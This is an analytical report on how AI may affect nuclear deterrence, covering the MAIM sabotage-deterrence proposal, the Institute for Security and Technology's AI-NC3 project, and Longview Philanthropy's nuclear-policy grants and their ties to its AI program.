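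States could also protect their arsenals, and so preserve deterrence, in ways that would make accidents more likely. Winter-Levy expected threatened states to respond much as Robichaud had described, by building more warheads and perhaps delegating launch authority. They might also add decoys, drive their launchers faster and communicate with them less.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take the possibility of AI-enabled dominance much more seriously. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might reveal submarines and mobile launchers or make missile defense work. Their list of possible "superweapons" even includes the fog of war machine, because a state could use it to hide its intentions as well as its retaliatory forces.

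Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, by covert cyberattack or, at the extreme, by striking data centers. The threat of sabotage should deter states from trying. They say MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers, but that keeping it stable would take work. They recommend clear escalation ladders, more transparency about data centers, and building them far from cities.

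MAIM is in effect an answer to the commitment problem. In the example above, the declining state fights because its chance of winning will fall from 50% to 20%. If it could reliably stop its rival's AI project, its chance of winning would not fall and it would not have that reason for war. But sabotaging the project would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state, which might retaliate.

Fearon rejects the claim that AGI could matter as much as the nuclear revolution, citing *Superintelligence Strategy* as an example of it. He argues that AGI is unlikely to let one state dominate another that has nuclear weapons. If he is right, leaders have much less reason to risk a war over a data center. Winter-Levy, who mentioned Dan Hendrycks by name, pointed out that overwhelming technological superiority did not bring the United States victory in Vietnam or against the Taliban.

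MAIM also faces practical objections. Mueller's chapter is about deterring preventive attacks on AI, and many of the defenses he discusses, such as concealing facilities, hardening them and spreading them among allies, would weaken MAIM. He notes that a victim may not know who carried out a covert attack, which makes it hard to deter such attacks by threatening punishment. Some attacks would also be so cheap that a state might try them even with little chance of success. Miles Brundage, another contributor, sees an important difference between striking out of fear and enforcing well-defined safety standards that a state has broken. MAIM would need a similarly clear trigger, but Hendrycks and colleagues themselves count setting thresholds and monitoring rival projects among the "wicked problems" that have no purely technical fix.

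Gentzel asks how frameworks such as MAIM "can be improved upon", which commits him neither to accepting nor to rejecting it.

### Riding out an attack, and using AI to calm a crisis

The same question in his agenda mentions "rideout strategies". In nuclear policy, a state with a ride-out posture absorbs an attack before retaliating, so it does not have to launch based only on a warning. Britain makes this easier by giving its submarine commanders a letter from the prime minister, which may contain orders to retaliate, to open if they conclude that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

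Riding out an attack makes sense only if enough weapons will survive it. A state that expects to keep five of its 100 launchers can wait and check whether an alarm is real, but one that expects to keep none may feel that it has to act on the alarm. AI-enabled targeting could therefore make false warnings more dangerous even if nobody used it to attack. Gentzel may also mean something broader by ride-out, since he lists it among defenses specific to AI and separately asks when physical, digital and cognitive defenses would make a society more resilient.

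His remaining question is which "de-escalatory, diplomatic, and arms-control uses of AI" are most valuable. One candidate from his own writing is concealing retaliatory forces. Brundage suggests using AI to help verify agreements. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, applies Fearon's mechanisms to very rapid AI progress. It recommends speeding up AI applications that reduce the risk of war and negotiating early over how to share the power that AI brings. Such a deal would address the commitment problem directly if states could make it binding. However, the essay predicts that the danger will rise before AI tools are strong and trusted enough to help.

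In his CSIS paper, Gentzel argues that rivals tend to suspect each other's governments of revealing only what suits them, even when officials are trying to be honest. He thinks independent institutions could share information and propose arms control more credibly, provided their funding and affiliations do not make them look biased.

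## What has Longview funded on AI and nuclear risk, and how does this connect with its AI work?

Longview's nuclear program pays for work at independent institutions of this kind, including think tanks and universities. Longview Philanthropy reasons that a small circle of decision-makers and advisers shapes nuclear policy, and its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund tries to reach them by three routes:

- Applied research produces proposals that officials could adopt quickly when a political opportunity arises.
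- Track 2 dialogues bring together unofficial experts from rival states, and in track 1.5 dialogues officials also take part. Both can keep rivals talking when formal diplomacy has stalled.
- Talent development prepares people with technical training for the government jobs where policy is made.

It is hard to establish how much of the program's money goes to AI. Gentzel's MATS profile gives a figure of roughly half, but this covers only his own grantmaking budget and includes other emerging technologies. The profile has no date or dollar amount. The best public evidence therefore comes from individual grants. The best-documented AI grant went to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank that connects technologists with policymakers.

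### The AI-NC3 project

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) had been working on AI and international security since 2017, according to its paper *AI and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*. With support from the US State Department, it had also proposed measures to limit the use of AI in weapon systems and improve communication between governments.

The new project began in November 2024. In the Institute for Security and Technology (IST)'s *IST Launching New Initiative with Support from Longview Philanthropy* (2024), Robichaud said everyone had heard "the familiar appeals for more research and confidence-building", but he thought IST stood out for its focus on concrete steps. Gentzel wanted to identify the specific uses of AI that could undermine or improve nuclear command and control, and expected IST's research and wargaming to show which threats and opportunities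 deserved priority.

On 10 April 2025, IST held a workshop in Washington for people from the military, government, industry, academia and civil society. Participants considered how new forms of AI in NC3 might change deterrence and strategic stability over the next five years. IST wrote two primers to give them the same facts to start from, and later published both.

One primer describes the parts of NC3 that handle strategic warning, decision support and "adaptive targeting", which means changing targets as new intelligence arrives. Sylvia Mishra, who led the project, said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Separating the hype from reality* (2025) that she and her co-authors chose these parts because they expected AI integration there to be the most extensive and the most dangerous.

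The other primer, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025), covers the AI itself. Mishra and Reiner describe a US system called Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 sensors so that operators can assess threats to North America faster. Military, commercial and government data were previously kept in separate systems. They also note that the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI directly, whereas by 2025 US Strategic Command was openly planning to use it. They thank Gentzel and Robichaud for Longview's "generous funding".

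Mishra and Reiner limited the workshop to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and left out artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. This made the workshop more manageable and matched the AI they believed was already in NC3. But they wrote that the most advanced AI had moved on to general-purpose tools that can plan and carry out complex work. Since the workshop covered the next five years, leaving out the most general systems may have excluded some of the most important changes.

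IST published three main findings from the workshop in December 2025, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025):

1. Strategic stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions. Without them, AI in NC3 makes miscalculation and inadvertent escalation more likely.
2. Policymakers, militaries and technologists urgently need war games designed for AI in NC3, so they can see how decision-support tools perform under stress.
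3. No existing framework credibly covers how to certify and verify AI in military systems, let alone in NC3.

These are experts' judgments from a meeting, not experimental results. The first resembles the general appeals that Robichaud had found too familiar. The second shows how much work remained, since Gentzel had hoped at the launch that wargaming would help set priorities. The third is the most useful because it identifies something people could build. A certification process might specify, for example, how many false alarms a warning model may produce and what evidence its developer must provide.

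Longview renewed its support at the same time. The second phase has an executive committee and four working groups, on competition between states, global perspectives, technical trends, and norms and governance. IST wants to keep human operators "in-the-loop" and produce standards for testing AI in nuclear systems, while preserving effective deterrence. It therefore assumes that militaries will integrate some AI, as Robichaud did in 2022. Someone who thinks militaries should keep AI out of NC3 altogether might worry that better standards would make them more willing to adopt it. But standards could also give officials grounds to reject an unsafe system.

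The committee includes people who could get the recommendations considered. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026) lists John Shanahan, a retired general; Todd Sriver, the acting head of an office for nuclear integration; and Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its warnings about superintelligence. The committee met online in November 2025 and in San Francisco in April 2026, and 83 people attended a larger session in Washington in May.

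Three of Longview's four nuclear grantmakers are working group members: Gentzel on competition, Maximilian Hoell on global perspectives and Shane Ward on norms. They bring relevant knowledge, but they are also helping to shape recommendations that their employer pays for. Gentzel has warned that this kind of tie can make an institution look biased. IST's policy makes authors alone responsible for its publications, which helps, but the project's conclusions still can't be assumed to be wholly separate from Longview's views.

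IST has also published a newer primer on US nuclear command, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), which explains the "always/never" requirement. The system must always be able to carry out a president's order to launch, and must never allow an unauthorized or accidental launch. These goals conflict, so AI that helps with one may undermine the other. For instance, software that found new paths for messages through a damaged network would help a president's order get through, but might also allow an unauthorized launch if an adversary could use it to insert a false order.

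In the summer of 2026, IST staff discussed their emerging findings with practitioners at a Strategic Command symposium (Cortino 2026, *IST at STRATCOM*). IST planned to deliver its final recommendations to senior decision-makers by late 2026, and does not appear to have published them by early December.

The size of Longview's grants to the project does not appear to be public either. The Institute for Security and Technology's launch and renewal announcements don't include it, and its *2025 Annual Report* names Longview as a donor without listing an amount.

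### The consortium's grants

Longview also funds nuclear work through the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, a group of funders that started in April 2025. Its members invited applications in five areas through the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025). The first area was emerging technologies, with AI as the first example. In January 2026, the consortium announced that it had chosen 12 of nearly 500 applications for awards totaling $5.44 million.

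Longview supported ten of the 12, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026):

| Recipient | Subject | Total award |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | Deterrence and managing escalation | $680,000 |
| New America | Whether deterrence can recover after it fails | $650,000 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Verifying the Outer Space Treaty | $600,000 |
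| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Modeling the effects of nuclear war | $491,000 |
| Council on Strategic Risks | Talks on keeping nuclear weapons out of space | $487,000 |
| Verification Research, Training and Information Centre | Estimating China's nuclear program from open sources | $473,500 |
| Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania | Confidence-building, US-China competition and emerging technologies | $385,000 |
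| Center for a New American Security | Russian opportunism during a crisis in two regions | $317,500 |
| Foreign Policy Research Institute | Nuclear escalation in orbit | $275,000 |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | A positive agenda between China and the West | $190,000 |

These ten awards total about $4.55 million. Longview paid only part of that because each award had other funders, and the consortium did not publish each member's share. Longview did not support the other two awards, which went to Inter Mediate for work on crisis channels and arms control, and to Search for Common Ground for a modeling project.

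None of the 12 project titles mentions AI. The closest is the title of Perry World House's project, which refers to emerging technologies. That project received about 8% of the $4.55 million. Three of the 12 projects are about space, and they received about $1.36 million in total, or 30%.

The list of awards does not suggest that AI dominated the first round, although AI was prominent in the call. But a title is weak evidence of what a project contains, since a study of escalation could easily include AI. The awards also don't cover everything the members fund. The consortium told applicants that individual members might contact them even if the group did not select them, and Longview funds IST's project separately.

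The second call opened in April 2026 and closed on 29 May. The Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) drops the separate category for emerging technologies and puts AI, alongside space and cyber, in a broader category on escalation and crisis instability. The consortium raised the maximum award from $750,000 to $1 million and expected to announce decisions in late fall or winter. It does not appear to have announced any by early December 2026, so it is too early to tell whether AI proposals did better this time.

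### Links with Longview's AI program

Longview runs its AI and nuclear grantmaking as separate programs. Its *About* page lists ten people on the AI team, led by Michael Aird, and four on the nuclear team. Some of the staff who advise or write for donors work across both programs. Donors can give to the Frontier AI Fund or the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund.

The subjects overlap more than this structure suggests. Ajay Karpur leads the AI program's grantmaking on preventing the theft and sabotage of frontier AI systems. Sabotage is also central to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the deterrence proposal that Gentzel asks how to improve. The two programs' goals could conflict, because better protection for AI projects would make them safer from criminals and spies but would also weaken a deterrent that depends on rivals being able to disable them.

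Will Hodgkins leads grantmaking on technical AI governance, including "compute verification", which means checking how others use the computing power behind AI. Nuclear arms control raises a similar problem, because each side needs evidence that the other is complying, but neither wants to reveal its secrets.

Longview's descriptions of its teams and funds don't mention any joint grants by the two programs or explain who would handle a proposal that suited both, though joint grants may exist. For example, the RAND initiative that helped commission the essays on AGI and international security lists Longview as a donor, but that doesn't establish which program paid. The acknowledgment in IST's primer is clearer because it names the nuclear fund's two managers.

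The most visible links are through people. Gentzel mentors fellows at MATS on nuclear questions and military uses of AI. He looks for fellows who know something about national security, game theory, or AI-enabled military and influence capabilities. Another of his MATS profiles mentions making society more resilient to "AGI-enabled attacks", so his interests extend to the kind of AI that the IST workshop left out. He gives fellows advice and feedback, but this does not show that Longview has made a grant to MATS.

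Hoell learned about AI through the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator, which the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) runs for mid-career specialists. IST chose 26 people from more than 100 applicants, according to its *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026). The program includes technical training in the San Francisco Bay Area and practical work on policy. It resembles the talent development that Longview funds, but the Carnegie Corporation of New York pays for it. Carnegie says in *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc* (2025) that it funds the program because most nuclear experts in universities and civil society lack the technical knowledge to assess how AI will affect deterrence and arms control.

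### Is the funding reducing the risk?

James McKeon of the Carnegie Corporation told Axios that every day without nuclear use is a success in one sense, but that the consortium wanted to be more specific (*Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025). It needs to be, because funders can learn very little about whether their grants worked from the absence of nuclear war alone. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, and a very successful set of grants cuts it to 0.9%. The chance of a decade without nuclear war would rise from about 90.4% to 91.4%. That would be a great achievement, but such a decade would be almost as likely without the grants.

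Another difficulty is that results depend on governments, an objection Robichaud raised to MacArthur's "big bets". A grantee could do excellent work that officials ignore, or recommend something they were going to do anyway. Robichaud told Axios that people might look back on the consortium's launch as the time when the field "was revitalized" by new donors and new expertise. Growth in the field would be easier to observe, but it is only a means of reducing risk.

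Longview tries to deal with these problems. Before recommending a grant, its staff ask what would happen without the money, and they give donors the best case against the grant and numerical predictions of what it will achieve. They later compare the results with their expectations and ask whether they would make the same grant again, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*. Predictions about intermediate steps, such as whether a military adopts a testing standard, would be much easier to check than predictions about war. But Longview writes these assessments for donors, so outsiders can't use them to judge the IST grant.

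Longview says it investigates afresh before renewing a grant, so its renewal of funding for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) suggests that Longview's staff thought the first phase had gone well. The strong praise for the project in IST's annual report is less persuasive because three of the four people quoted are on the project's executive committee, and the fourth, Ramsay Brown, is listed in IST's *AI-NC3 Working Group Chairs*.

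The consortium's own criteria are a reasonable test. In its second call, it gave low priority to meetings that don't specify how they will produce measurable changes, and to publications with no plan for getting anyone to use them. IST has a plan, since its committee is supposed to take the recommendations to the Pentagon, Strategic Command, the National Security Council and AI companies. But the public results so far are mostly primers, meetings and access to officials. The evidence of lower risk would be much stronger if Strategic Command adopted a certification standard from the project and then rejected or repaired a system that failed it.
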